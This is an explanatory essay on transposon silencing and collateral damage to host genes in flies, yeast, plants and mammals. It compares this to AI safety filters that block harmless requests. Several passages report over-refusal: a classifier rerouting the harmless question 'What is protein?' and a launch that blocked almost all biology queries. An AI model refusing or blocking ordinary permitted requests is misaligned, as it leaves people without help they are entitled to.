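# Transposon silencing and its damage to host genes, compared with AI safety filters that block harmless content

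## Transposons, gene silencing and AI safety filters

Transposons are DNA sequences that can copy or move themselves to new places in a genome. They often do damage where they land, and plants, animals and fungi have evolved ways to silence them. The same machinery sometimes silences genes that the organism needs. Biologists call this harm genomic auto-immunity, by analogy with diseases in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue. Companies that offer AI models to the public have a problem that looks similar, because the filters they build to stop dangerous requests also stop harmless ones.

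One strain of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* carries a fragment of a transposon inside the gene *alt*. The fly's defences against the fragment also shut off the neighbouring gene *Mps1* in the cells that produce eggs (Miller, Dorador and colleagues, *Off-target piRNA gene silencing in Drosophila melanogaster*, 2023). Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, depends on *Mps1*. Egg cells without its protein start separating their chromosomes too early (Gilliland, Hughes and colleagues, *The Multiple Roles of Mps1 in Drosophila Female Meiosis*, 2007).

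The chatbot case comes from *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI. In June 2026, the day after the AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Fable 5, a journalist asked the model "What is protein?" and a safety filter redirected the question to a less capable model. Soon afterwards, Fable 5 answered the same question normally.

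### Genes, RNA and chromatin

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA, a shorter-lived molecule that uses nearly the same chemical letters. Most of the genes that matter here carry instructions for a protein, and the RNA takes those instructions to the part of the cell that builds it. Biologists call the copying transcription, and a cell expresses a gene when it makes the gene's product. Transcription starts at the promoter, a stretch of DNA at the beginning of the gene where the copying machinery attaches. A gene with a broken or inaccessible promoter produces little or no RNA, even if the rest of its sequence is intact.

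The new RNA copy of a typical animal or plant gene contains introns, which the cell cuts out before it uses the RNA, and exons, which remain. According to Lehner (2025), in *Silencing by the HUSH Epigenetic Transcriptional Repressor Complex*, introns make up 80 to 90 percent of a mammalian gene and average 6,000 letters in length, while exons average 150.

DNA in a cell winds around proteins called histones, and together they form chromatin. The transcription machinery can reach genes where chromatin is open, but tightly packed chromatin, or heterochromatin, mostly keeps it out. Cells mark the DNA they pack away by attaching small chemical tags called methyl groups to one spot on a histone (lysine 9 of histone H3, or H3K9). *Double-edged sword*, a review of transposon silencing and its side effects (Choi and Lee, 2020), explains that many species also attach methyl groups to the DNA itself,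 though fruit flies do not. These tags leave the DNA sequence unchanged, so a cell can lose the use of an intact gene.

### What transposons do

Transposons differ from host genes, which serve the organism. Most human transposons are retrotransposons, which spread by a copy-and-paste route. The cell transcribes the transposon into RNA, an enzyme called reverse transcriptase copies the RNA back into DNA, and the new DNA is inserted elsewhere in the genome, often far from the original. The original stays in place, so each round adds a copy. DNA transposons use a cut-and-paste route instead, in which an enzyme called transposase cuts the element out and inserts it elsewhere. Their numbers can still rise, because the cell may repair the gap using an intact copy of the element as a template. According to the review *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome*, some transposons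 of either kind carry no enzyme of their own and move only with enzymes that other transposons encode.

Retrotransposons copy themselves through RNA, and cells remove introns from RNA. Each new copy is therefore one long stretch of DNA without the introns that interrupt ordinary genes. Lehner describes a defence in human cells that recognises new copies by this lack of introns.

A transposon can break a gene by inserting itself into the middle of it. Early work cited by Miller and colleagues attributed about half of all spontaneous mutations with visible effects in fruit flies to transposon insertions, though the proportion may differ in other species. A transposon that lands beside a gene can also disturb it, since many transposons contain promoters and other control sequences that switch genes on or off. Transposons can also lead to rearranged chromosomes. When a cell lines up matching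 stretches of DNA to repair or exchange them, it can pair two copies of the same transposon from different places and join pieces of chromosome that do not belong together.

Damage in the germ cells, which give rise to eggs and sperm, is passed to the next generation or prevents reproduction. Haase (2022) reports in *An introduction to PIWI-interacting RNAs (piRNAs)* that mice and flies are often sterile when parts of their main germ-cell defence do not work.

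Despite the harm they cause, transposons have come to make up about 45 percent of the human genome according to *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome*, or roughly 47 percent according to *Transposable Elements Co-Option in Genome Evolution and Gene Regulation*. By comparison, less than 2 percent of human DNA codes for protein. DNA transposons make up only about 3 percent of the genome, and nearly all the remaining transposon DNA consists of retrotransposons. One retrotransposon, LINE-1, makes up about 17 percent of the genome and still copies itself in people.

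Figures above one half usually include repeated DNA unrelated to transposons, such as the short repeats at the centre of each chromosome. *Recent insights into crosstalk between genetic parasites and their host genome* reports that the first complete human genome sequence is 53.9 percent repetitive by this wider count.

The collateral damage from silencing depends more on where transposons are than on how many there are. Nikitin (2026), in *Telomere-to-telomere co-mapping of transposable elements and human genes*, mapped about 3.7 million transposon copies against the points where transcription of human genes begins. He found an average of 15 transposons within 5,000 DNA letters on either side of such a point, and fewer than 1 percent of the points had none. The map records only location, and most of these transposons may do nothing. But almost every human gene is close enough to a transposon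 that silencing might spread to it.

### Two ways to silence a transposon

Silencing means stopping a DNA sequence from being expressed. Cells do this mainly by destroying the RNA after transcription or by closing the chromatin so that transcription hardly happens.

In animal germ cells, both ways of silencing transposons rely on piRNAs, small RNAs of about 23 to 30 letters (21 in worms). Each piRNA sits in a protein of the PIWI family and guides it to any RNA with a complementary sequence, meaning one whose letters pair with the piRNA's. In the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, some PIWI proteins then cut the transposon's RNA. This removes the template for new copies, but the cell can still make more RNA from the transposon.

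Other PIWI proteins work in the nucleus. They find the transposon's RNA during transcription and recruit enzymes that add methyl groups to the surrounding histones or DNA, which closes the chromatin. Haase describes this as a lasting restriction that germ cells establish and the adult body maintains in tissues that make few or no piRNAs. Plants reach a similar result with a different class of small RNAs.

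Both kinds of silencing can also affect host genes. A small RNA may match a gene's RNA closely enough to bind it. Chromatin marks may spread from a transposon into the DNA beside it, the danger that Choi and Lee's title refers to. In the *Mps1* flies, the problem spreads outwards from the transposon, and the cells begin to make piRNAs from the neighbouring genes as well.

### Refusal training and safety classifiers

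Developers of AI models also use two main methods. One is refusal training, which teaches a language model to decline requests judged harmful. Before this stage, the model has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it, and it will continue a harmful text about as readily as a harmless one. Developers then show the model many requests with good and bad replies, or score the replies it produces, and adjust it until it tends to give the preferred kind. This tendency is spread through the same numbers that hold everything else the model has learned, so there is no list of forbidden topics that an engineer could correct. Researchers use the term over-refusal for cases where the model declines harmless requests, usually ones that resemble harmful requests.

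A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model that reads the request, or the answer as the main model produces it, and scores how risky it looks. If the score is high enough, the system blocks or reroutes the exchange. Anthropic runs such classifiers on every user request to Fable 5. A flagged request may go to a less capable model, called a fallback, which Anthropic considers a far better experience for the user than a refusal. Because the classifier is separate, the developer can retrain it without changing the main model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such retraining, for which the company rewrote the classifier's rules and used new data.

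Refusal training and classifiers can fail independently. A classifier may block a question that the main model would have answered sensibly, and the model may refuse a question that no classifier flagged. The two failures can look much the same to the user, so it is easy to blame the wrong one.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Any system that sorts harmful items from harmless ones has four possible outcomes.

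| Outcome | In a genome | In an AI model with safety filters |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | The cell silences a transposon | The system stops a harmful request |
| Miss, or false negative | A transposon stays active | A harmful request gets an answer |
| False alarm, or false positive | The cell silences a host gene | The system stops a harmless request |
| Correct pass | A host gene stays active | A harmless request gets an answer |

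A filter can avoid all misses by blocking everything, or all false alarms by blocking nothing. Between those extremes, a filter of a given quality can usually catch more harmful items only by also blocking more harmless ones. A better filter can reduce both errors, but developing one takes time, whether in a laboratory or through evolution.

Both biology and AI show signs of this tension. Blumenstiel and colleagues proposed that selection pushes the piRNA machinery of flies towards both sensitivity, so that it catches transposons, and specificity, so that it leaves genes alone. According to the review *Transposable elements in Drosophila*, they called the harm from poor specificity "genomic autoimmunity". In mice, the loss of a protein that limits piRNA production in adult germ cells causes sterility, and Haase notes the suggestion that the surplus piRNAs attack the animal's own RNA. If so,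 too much silencing can cause sterility, as can too little. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

The fly and chatbot cases do not fit the table equally well, however. The fly's defences correctly targeted the transposon but damaged a gene beside it, whereas the chatbot's filter blocked a harmless question that had no harmful request next to it. An engineer would call the first problem poor containment and the second poor classification, and they need different remedies. Anthropic also chose to block broadly and said so, while nobody chose the fly's error rate, since natural selection can only favour the flies that happen to leave more offspring.

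### The question

Biologists coined the term "genomic auto-immunity" and have used it to explain what they observe. For example, Wang, Barbash and Kelleher (2020) used it in *Adaptive evolution among cytoplasmic piRNA proteins leads to decreased genomic auto-immunity* to explain why the proteins of the piRNA pathway keep changing over evolutionary time. Extending the idea to AI safety filters is a proposal. It is still unclear whether broad suppression and collateral damage trade off in the same way in both systems, and whether knowing this would help people who build filters.

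A yes to the first question would not settle the second. Smoke alarms and medical tests also trade misses against false alarms, and general detection theory covers that trade-off without genetics. To be useful to engineers, the comparison has to offer something more specific, such as a pattern in where collateral damage falls or a way of limiting it that filter designers have overlooked. It is reasonable to look for this in the piRNA defence because a form of it was probably already present in the ancestor of all arthropods more than 500 million years ago, so selection has had a long time to act on its errors.

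The comparison is also open to doubt, because a small RNA recognises a sequence, while a classifier has to estimate what a person might do with an answer. Anthropic points out that much of biology is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes, and that skilled attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A filter given only the words of a request can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone building a weapon if both write the same thing.

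## How small RNAs find transposons and sometimes hit host genes

To silence a transposon with piRNAs, a cell needs piRNAs that match it. Fruit flies make most of theirs from piRNA clusters, regions of the genome where fragments of old transposons have accumulated. In *Retrovirus insertions in host transcripts trigger de novo piRNA immunity*, Rafanel, Protsenko and colleagues (2026) compare the clusters to memory banks of past invasions. Most of the fragments can no longer move, but they still resemble active transposons elsewhere in the genome, so piRNAs made from the fragments also match the active copies.

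A cluster called *flamenco*, on the fly's X chromosome, is several hundred thousand DNA letters long and is transcribed from a single promoter. It protects the follicle cells, which surround the developing egg. Follicle cells are body cells and leave no descendants, but some transposons related to retroviruses become active in them, form virus-like particles and infect the egg cell. Other clusters supply small RNAs in the germ cells, which need the proteins Rhino, Deadlock and Cutoff to transcribe these clusters. Some clusters seem dispensable, either because they match only inactive transposons or because other clusters do the same job.

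### From cluster to piRNA

A cell can transcribe either strand of its DNA. Transcribing a transposon in its normal direction produces sense RNA, which carries the instructions for the transposon's enzymes. Transcribing the opposite strand produces antisense RNA, whose letters pair with those of the sense RNA. A piRNA must therefore be antisense to bind a transposon's sense RNA. A cluster produces antisense RNA wherever it contains a transposon fragment that lies backwards relative to the direction of transcription.

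The cell first copies the cluster into a long single strand of RNA and moves the strand to the cytoplasm. There the protein Armitage attaches to the RNA and helps the enzyme Zucchini cut it step by step from one end towards the other, a process called phased production. Each piece is roughly as long as a piRNA, and a PIWI protein takes it up as a guide. Flies have three PIWI proteins: Piwi, Aubergine and Argonaute3. Phased production supplies Piwi and Aubergine. It also leaves a trace in sequencing data, where neighbouring piRNAs from the same RNA tend to lie a single letter apart and the letter U often follows the end of each one.

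Germ cells also run the ping-pong loop, which needs the proteins Aubergine and Argonaute3. An antisense piRNA guides Aubergine to the RNA of an active transposon, which Aubergine cuts and destroys. The cell turns one of the pieces into a sense piRNA, which guides Argonaute3 to cut antisense RNA from a cluster. A piece of that RNA becomes a new antisense piRNA for Aubergine. Both proteins cut their target at the point ten letters along the guide piRNA, so the two piRNAs from one round overlap by exactly ten letters. The protein Spindle-E brings Aubergine to the area around the nucleus where the loop runs.

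An active transposon makes a lot of RNA for Aubergine to cut, so the loop should produce the most piRNAs against the most active transposons. Wang and colleagues describe this as a proposed form of self-regulation.

According to Ugolini and Halic (2018), in *Fidelity in RNA-based recognition of transposable elements*, Piwi carries its piRNA into the nucleus and closes the chromatin there, in flies through H3K9 methylation. The match between the piRNA and its target RNA triggers assembly of the full silencing complex, according to Vienna BioCenter's *The beginning of the end*. Organisms from fission yeast to mammals use small RNAs to direct heterochromatin to specific sites in the genome, though *The piRNA pathway mediates transcriptional silencing of LTR retrotransposons* notes that the mechanisms differ greatly.

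### Immunity to a transposon the genome has never met

Flies inherit part of this defence from their mothers, who load piRNAs into their eggs. Long before anyone had discovered piRNAs, researchers saw that certain crosses between fly strains gave sterile daughters while the reverse crosses gave fertile ones. *Transposable elements in Drosophila* explains that a mother who carries a particular transposon passes on both the transposon and piRNAs against it, but if only the father carries it, the offspring receive the transposon without those piRNAs. Biologists call the resulting sterility hybrid dysgenesis, and at least three transposons can cause it in *D. melanogaster*, including the *P* element.

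The sterility can wear off. Ugolini and Halic discuss an experiment in which daughters who had inherited the *P* element from their fathers regained fertility as they aged. By then they were making piRNAs against the element from clusters also inherited from their fathers, and the experimenters found new transposon insertions in the clusters.

Such results support the trap model, the standard account of how flies acquire immunity to transposons. In this model, a new transposon spreads freely until a copy lands by chance in an active cluster, which acts as the trap. This eventually happens to any transposon that keeps jumping. The cell then transcribes that copy with the rest of the cluster, makes piRNAs from it and silences every matching copy in the genome.

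The RNA from a cluster is an ordinary single strand made by the same enzyme that transcribes most genes, so the model does not explain how a cell selects which RNA to cut into piRNAs. Isolated transposons outside clusters sometimes produce piRNAs too.

Rafanel and colleagues studied a recent invasion by *Tirant*, a retrovirus-like transposon that probably entered *D. melanogaster* from its close relative *D. simulans* between about 1940 and 1950. They examined fly strains collected around the world between 1930 and 1970, along with the laboratory strain used for the reference genome. To measure immunity to *Tirant*, they built a test gene that uses the transposon's control sequences and stains follicle cells when it is active. The test gene stayed active in strains without *Tirant*. All 13 strains with *Tirant* silenced it to some degree, eight completely and five partly or weakly.

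In ten of the 13 strains, the source of the immunity was on the X chromosome. Eight of those ten had a single copy of *Tirant* inserted backwards in *flamenco*, and microscope images suggest that the other two do as well. Most of these insertions arose independently. A copy 86,000 letters from the *flamenco* promoter silenced the test gene fully, while one about 400,000 letters away had almost no effect, probably because transcription fades along the cluster. These results match the trap model's predictions.

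In the other three strains, some or all of the immunity came from other chromosomes. In two of these strains, *Tirant* had inserted backwards into *Fs(2)Ket*, a host gene for a protein that helps carry cargo into the nucleus. In the third, it had inserted into another host gene, *cactus*. Each insertion was in the gene's 3′ untranslated region, the stretch after the protein instructions. None of these sites was a known piRNA cluster.

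Rafanel and colleagues then copied *Fs(2)Ket*, with *Tirant* inside it, into flies that had no piRNAs against *Tirant*. The copy completely silenced the test gene and also silenced active *Tirant* elements elsewhere in the genome. Next they added a strong stop signal to the copy just upstream of *Tirant*, so that transcription ended before reaching it. Silencing disappeared, and *Tirant* piRNAs fell more than 30-fold. The copy still contained the same *Tirant* sequence, so silencing required the cell to transcribe that sequence as part of the gene's RNA.

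The direction of the insertion also mattered. Two of the strains had *Tirant* at the same position in a third host gene, which doesn't code for a protein, but the copies faced opposite ways and only the backwards one led to piRNAs. The team also put a 2,000-letter piece of *Tirant* in the tail of an artificial gene for a fluorescent protein. The piece caused silencing only when it faced backwards, and the effect was weaker than with *Fs(2)Ket*.

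At least in a fly's follicle cells, a backwards insertion in the tail of an active gene can be enough to trigger silencing of a transposon, even if no copy has landed in a cluster. Rafanel and colleagues point to evidence that these cells select the right RNA partly by its composition. Retrotransposons contain an unusual amount of the letter A, so their antisense RNA is rich in U, which a protein called Fs(1)Yb favours. This would let a cell respond to a transposon it had never encountered. Wild koalas may have a similar defence. Researchers have linked their immunity to a current retrovirus to a single backwards insertion in the tail of a host gene.

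To provide this kind of immunity, the cell cuts up some of the host gene's RNA that it might otherwise have used. It makes piRNAs from the *Tirant* insertion and also from the stretch of *Fs(2)Ket* RNA that follows it. The piRNAs from the gene run in the same direction as its RNA and can't pair with it, so they should not silence the gene. Both *Fs(2)Ket* and *cactus* produce several versions of their RNA, and *Tirant* sits in a less common version of each. Rafanel and colleagues take this as a sign that selection kept the insertions that did the least harm. They think that insertions in genes give quick, temporary protection until a more stable one appears in a cluster. About 5 percent fewer eggs hatched where *Tirant* was active, so the measured benefit of silencing it was modest.

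### Detecting abnormal RNA

Fission yeast, a single-celled fungus, has no piRNAs, but it can also silence DNA that is new to it. Ugolini and Halic set out a model of how it does this. Yeast cells constantly break down old RNA, and Argonaute, a protein related to PIWI, picks up some of the scraps. Most genes yield almost only sense scraps, which can't pair with the gene's own RNA. But a newly inserted transposon may land backwards near an existing promoter, and the cell will then transcribe it in both directions, producing antisense scraps as well. These guide Argonaute to the transposon's RNA, and once there are enough of them, they trigger heterochromatin formation.

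*Study uncovers how cells identify and silence unwanted jumping genes* (2026), an announcement from St. Jude, the American research hospital where Halic works, describes a laboratory experiment that followed this process during an invasion. The team put an invasive transposon into yeast cells and let it jump, then sequenced the places where it landed, counted the copies and measured the RNA. Strains that at first made more RNA from the transposon silenced it better, and success depended on the number of copies and where they had landed. Other foreign DNA set off the same response if it produced enough RNA. *RNAi-based discrimination of exogenous DNA by mitotic heterochromatin in fission yeast* reports a similar response to plasmids, which are small loops of DNA separate from the chromosomes. Transcription from a plasmid produces small RNAs that bring heterochromatin to it.

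This kind of detection requires no record of earlier invaders, but it produces its own errors. St. Jude reports that yeast cells that silence transposons this way grow more slowly at first, which Halic attributes to heterochromatin spreading into nearby genes. The silencing is worth the slower growth only if the transposon would otherwise have multiplied.

A second risk comes from the small amounts of antisense RNA that host genes produce. Yeast normally destroys this RNA before it can cause trouble. When Halic's group deleted Rrp6, an enzyme that destroys much of it, the cells began to make small RNAs against their own protein-coding genes and packed some of those genes into heterochromatin. The silencing machinery was unchanged, but it now had more stray RNA to respond to, and some of that RNA crossed the threshold for silencing.

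Other organisms respond to different irregularities. In the yeast *Cryptococcus neoformans*, the machinery that removes introns tends to stall on transposon RNA, and the delay attracts silencing proteins. The mould *Neurospora crassa* silences DNA that has no partner on the matching chromosome during meiosis, such as a new insertion carried by only one parent. The plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* seems to destroy a new transposon's RNA at first and to close the chromatin only when the number of copies passes a threshold. Worm piRNAs can pair with almost any RNA in the germ cells, but the protein CSR-1 helps keep them off the worm's own active genes.

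### Why the silencing proteins keep changing

Many piRNA pathway proteins seem to evolve adaptively, even though the defence also updates its own piRNAs. According to an analysis that Wang and colleagues cite, 22 of 26 of these proteins show signs of adaptive evolution in one or both of two fruit fly species. *The evolution of RNAi as a defence against viruses and transposable elements* places Aubergine and two other piRNA proteins among the fastest-evolving 5 percent in the fly genome. In *RNA-Interference Pathways Display High Rates of Adaptive Protein Evolution in Multiple Invertebrates*, Palmer, Hadfield and Obbard (2018) compared six insects and two worms and found faster adaptive change in small-RNA genes than in other genes. Most of the difference came from genes that probably defend against viruses or transposons.

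Biologists usually detect this kind of change with the McDonald–Kreitman test. Some DNA changes alter a protein and others are silent. The test compares the two kinds between species, where they have become fixed, and within a species, where they are still variants that some individuals carry:

(altering differences ÷ silent differences between species) ÷ (altering variants ÷ silent variants within the species)

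A result above 1 suggests that selection has favoured some of the changes. The test does not show why, and there are three main explanations.

The oldest explanation for why the silencing proteins keep evolving is an arms race, in which transposons evolve ways to block or evade the proteins and the proteins evolve in response. A second, related explanation is that the proteins must adapt after each invasion because new transposons behave differently, even if the transposons never evolve a counter-defence. The third is the genomic auto-immunity hypothesis, which Blumenstiel and colleagues proposed in 2016. Under this hypothesis, selection favours sensitivity when transposon activity is rising and specificity, which spares host genes, when activity is low. The proteins keep evolving because transposon activity keeps rising and falling.

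| Hypothesis | Simplest prediction across species | Simplest prediction for a fly given another species' protein |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Faster change in species with more transposons | The fly's own protein silences its transposons better |
| Retuning after invasion | Faster change after recent invasions | The fly's own protein silences recent arrivals better |
| Genomic auto-immunity | Similar rates whatever the present number of transposons | The foreign protein represses more host genes |

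*The birth of piRNAs* raises an objection to the idea of an arms race: transposons, unlike viruses, cannot counteract the piRNA machinery. This claim is disputed, and Wang and colleagues cite work suggesting that changes in Rhino helped flies escape a protein made by a transposon.

*Rapid evolution and conserved function of the piRNA pathway* raises the possibility that, under the auto-immunity hypothesis, selection favours longer piRNAs because they are more specific. The assembled *D. melanogaster* genome has about 140 million letters, or 280 million counting both strands. If the letters were random, a given sequence of 23 letters would turn up by chance in about one in 250,000 such genomes, and a sequence of 15 letters in roughly one in four. Real genomes are far from random, but the risk of hitting a host gene clearly depends on how much of a piRNA has to match. In the *Tirant* strains,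 an old relative of *Tirant* with about 60 percent of the same letters gave no useful protection, so a loose resemblance is not enough.

Blumenstiel, Kingan and colleagues (2025), in *Nested likelihood-ratio testing of the nonsynonymous:synonymous ratio suggests greater adaptation*, tested the predictions by comparing 31 piRNA genes with more than 8,700 others in *D. melanogaster* and in two flies with more transposons, *D. ananassae* and *D. willistoni*. The ratio of protein-altering to silent differences was 2.9 times as high in piRNA genes as in other genes in *D. melanogaster*, but 1.9 times as high in *D. ananassae*. *D. willistoni* fell in between and did not differ reliably from *D. melanogaster*. When the team also accounted for variation within each species, the difference between *D. melanogaster* and *D. ananassae* was significant in their preferred statistical model but not in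 a fuller one.

The proteins did not change faster in species with more transposons, which is evidence against the simplest arms-race hypothesis. The simplest auto-immunity hypothesis predicts similar rates in every species, and it also fits the data poorly. Blumenstiel and colleagues point out that a more complicated version of either hypothesis could still be right. *D. melanogaster* has recently spread from Africa across the world and picked up new transposons, while the other two species may be closer to equilibrium. A recent rise in transposon activity would put pressure on the proteins under all three hypotheses. The changes may also have little to do with transposons, because piRNAs have other functions, such as suppressing genes that bias sperm production in their own favor. Evolutionary rates alone probably can't distinguish between these explanations, so an experiment on what the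 changed proteins do is more informative.

### Swapping proteins between species

Wang and colleagues carried out such an experiment with the genes *aub*, *spn-E* and *armi*, which encode the proteins Aubergine, Spindle-E and Armitage. For each gene, they started with *D. melanogaster* females that had no working copy and were completely sterile. They gave some of these flies a working *D. melanogaster* copy and others the *D. simulans* copy, inserted at the same place in the genome. The two species diverged around 1.5 million years ago, and their versions of the proteins differ at many points.

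Both species' versions of the genes restored fertility, but the *D. melanogaster* versions restored more. Lower production of the *D. simulans* proteins can't easily explain the difference, since their genes were about as active as the native ones, or more active.

The team first measured how well each version silenced transposons. Most transposon families showed no difference. In all five families that showed one, the foreign *D. simulans* protein silenced the transposon better. If *D. melanogaster* proteins had adapted to control the transposons in their own genome, one would expect the opposite. Wang and colleagues suggest that the transposons have instead evolved to escape their own host's proteins. An arms race could produce this result at a time when the transposons were ahead.

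Five families are too few to support a firm conclusion. If each were equally likely to lean either way, all five would lean the same way in one case out of 16. One of the five was *Tirant*, which the *D. simulans* version of *spn-E* controlled better. *Tirant* probably reached *D. melanogaster* from *D. simulans* less than a century ago, so the *D. simulans* protein may have had longer to adjust to it, which would fit retuning after invasion.

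The results for host genes were clearer. Wang and colleagues counted genes whose activity fell by a factor of more than 1.5 when they added a working protein to the mutants. All three proteins lowered the activity of more genes than they raised, whichever species they came from. One or both versions of *aub* repressed 132 genes, and one or both versions of *armi* repressed 487. For both proteins, the *D. simulans* version repressed significantly more genes than the native one, as the auto-immunity hypothesis predicts for a protein that has not adapted to the host's RNA. The *D. simulans* version of *spn-E* showed no such increase.

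The extra damage to any single gene was slight. Of the 132 genes that *aub* repressed, 127 showed no significant difference between the two versions, as did 481 of the 487 that *armi* repressed. The evidence for extra damage is that activity across the genes was usually a little lower with the foreign protein. A small loss across many genes could still matter to selection over thousands of generations, but the experiment did not measure that.

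### Wrong matches or loose binding

A piRNA protein could repress a host gene because its piRNA happens to match the gene's RNA. If that were the main cause, the repressed genes should have many antisense piRNAs against them. But only 13 of the 132 *aub* genes and 50 of the 487 *armi* genes had more than a trace, a threshold the team set at an average of 50 sequenced piRNAs in at least one type of fly. The *D. simulans* proteins did not increase the number of antisense piRNAs against host genes, and with *D. simulans* *armi* they became scarcer.

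Wang and colleagues therefore favour another explanation, in which the proteins bind directly to host RNA without a matching piRNA. Other groups had already found Piwi and Armitage bound to host RNA in this way. The genes that *aub* repressed also overlapped more than expected with those whose RNA Aubergine is known to bind, though the overlap was only just significant. The foreign versions of *aub* and *armi* slightly increased the number of sense piRNAs from the repressed genes, as should happen if the proteins bind host RNA and the cell cuts it up like RNA from a cluster.

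The foreign proteins were also slightly worse at their normal job of making piRNAs. The *D. simulans* version of *aub* weakened the ping-pong loop, and with the *D. simulans* version of *armi*, piRNAs against 118 of 131 transposon and repeat families became less abundant. The changes were mostly less than twofold. Wang and colleagues connect this to the damage to host genes, because Aubergine or Armitage that is stuck to host RNA is not available to make piRNAs. A simple shortage of the foreign proteins would have reduced both piRNA production and the damage to host genes, but the damage rose as piRNA production fell.

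If they are right, greater sensitivity does not always mean lower specificity, or the reverse. A protein that binds host RNA less often would both spare host genes and make more piRNAs. The trade-off in the auto-immunity hypothesis would then apply only to changes that make a protein better at catching transposons and worse at avoiding genes. A more accurate set of piRNAs would also prevent only a small part of this damage.

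The team did not directly measure what the foreign proteins were bound to, and their gene activity data for *aub* came from one sample per type of fly. They also suggest that the extra damage could instead arise because the *D. simulans* proteins fit poorly with their partner proteins in *D. melanogaster* and so are left free to attach to host RNA. If so, the damage would be weaker evidence of selection to protect host genes.

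The experiment also put *D. simulans* proteins in *D. melanogaster* flies but not the reverse, so it is impossible to tell whether the *D. simulans* versions bind loosely everywhere or only to RNA they did not evolve with. Comparing rescued flies with sterile mutants is another problem, because some genes may have changed activity simply because the rescued flies had healthier ovaries. Lower fertility could come from repressed genes, weaker piRNA production or something else that the proteins do.

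All three proteins work in the cytoplasm, where a mistake uses up some of a gene's RNA but leaves the gene able to make more. Earlier swaps of the nuclear proteins Rhino, Deadlock and Cutoff had much larger effects, and the *D. simulans* versions sometimes behaved like nonfunctional proteins. The nuclear proteins have also evolved faster. In the 2025 comparison by Blumenstiel and colleagues, the ratio of protein-altering to silent differences in *D. melanogaster* was 3.9 times as high in genes for nuclear piRNA proteins as in other genes, and 2.6 times as high in genes for cytoplasmic ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that selection on the nuclear proteins is stronger because their mistakes do more harm, as misplaced heterochromatin can shut a host gene down altogether.

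## How silencing spreads from a transposon to nearby genes

Even when small RNAs correctly target a transposon, heterochromatin can spread past the transposon's end and shut down a host gene.

### Marking the transposon

Flies, plants and mammals start silencing in different ways. In a fly's germ cells, the transposon's unfinished RNA holds Piwi and its piRNA close to the DNA. Two proteins, Asterix and Panoramix, join them, and together they bring in an enzyme that methylates H3K9 on the surrounding histones. Flies have more than one such enzyme. Choi and Lee name Su(var)3-9 as the one involved, while Miller and colleagues name SETDB1.

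Plants silence transposons through RNA-directed DNA methylation, which depends on Pol IV and Pol V, two transcription enzymes that animals lack. Pol IV transcribes the transposon into RNA, a second enzyme makes the RNA double-stranded, and a third cuts it into small interfering RNAs. An Argonaute protein takes up one of these as a guide. Pol V transcribes the same stretch of DNA into another RNA, which serves as a scaffold. When the guide pairs with the scaffold, the enzymes DRM1 and DRM2 arrive and methylate the DNA.

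Mammals also use piRNAs to direct DNA methylation in germ cells, but they have a second defence that recognises DNA directly. It uses KRAB zinc finger proteins, a family with hundreds of members in humans and mice. Each protein has a row of small loops, the zinc fingers, that bind a particular DNA sequence. At its other end, the KRAB domain attaches to the protein TRIM28, which recruits mammalian SETDB1 to methylate H3K9. One target is the primer binding site, which retroviruses and their relatives need to copy their RNA into DNA, so a transposon can't easily lose that site and still copy itself.

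### How the marks extend

Once some histones carry the H3K9 mark, the cell can copy it onto neighbouring histones. The fly protein HP1a binds to histones that carry the mark. It also binds Su(var)3-9, which adds the mark to other histones nearby and can also bind to marked histones itself. The newly marked histones attract more of both proteins, and the cycle repeats.

According to the mass action model, a limited supply of heterochromatin proteins keeps this cycle from spreading from one transposon along a whole chromosome, as it otherwise could. Heterochromatin forms where these proteins are concentrated, and their concentration falls with distance from the starting point. Biologists first applied the model to the large blocks of permanent heterochromatin around the centres and at the ends of chromosomes. If a rearrangement puts an ordinary gene next to one of these blocks, the gene falls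 silent in some cells and stays active in others. The Su(var) genes, short for suppressor of variegation, are named this because flies with a faulty copy of one show less of this patchy silencing.

If the model is right, silencing should spread less from transposons in cells that have less of these proteins. Huang, Shukla and colleagues (2022) tested this in flies that carry a transposon called *1360* beside a gene for red eye pigment (*Species-specific chromatin landscape determines how transposable elements shape genome evolution*). The transposon partly silences the gene, so redder eyes mean weaker silencing. Flies with one working copy of certain Su(var) genes, instead of the usual two, had redder eyes.

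The model also predicts that a genome with a lot of permanent heterochromatin will have fewer of the proteins left for transposons elsewhere, because the heterochromatin binds them. Lee and Karpen (2017), in *Pervasive epigenetic effects of Drosophila euchromatic transposable elements impact their evolution*, compared *D. melanogaster* with *D. simulans*, which has less of this repetitive DNA and more active Su(var) genes. In the *1360* transposon family, marks spread from 14 percent of insertions in *D. melanogaster* and 78 percent in *D. simulans*. The share was generally higher in *D. simulans* for other families too, but the differences were smaller. Huang's team tested for the same relationship with repetitive DNA across six fly species and found a trend in the predicted direction, but it was not statistically significant.

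The supply of silencing proteins does not fully explain the spread. Heterochromatin sometimes skips a stretch of DNA and resumes further on, which a smooth fall in protein concentration would not produce. Huang and colleagues also found only weak correlations between a transposon's length and how strongly its marks spread, between 0.12 and 0.22 in most of their genomes, although a longer transposon should gather more of the proteins and spread its marks more strongly.

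Silencing can also spread through small RNAs made from the neighbouring DNA. Shpiz, Ryazansky and colleagues (2014), in *Euchromatic Transposon Insertions Trigger Production of Novel Pi- and Endo-siRNAs*, compared two fly strains with transposons in different places. They selected 291 insertions whose immediate surroundings produced small RNAs only in the strain with the transposon. The 1,000 DNA letters on either side of these insertions yielded 8,679 sequenced small RNAs in the strain with the transposon and 517 in the strain without it.

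The choice of sites guaranteed some of that contrast. The direction of the small RNAs is stronger evidence. Those to the left of a transposon came mostly from one DNA strand and those to the right mostly from the other, as expected if transcription starts inside the transposon and runs outwards both ways. Shpiz and colleagues then searched the genome for the same pattern in places with no recorded transposon. They examined five of these places and found a transposon in each.

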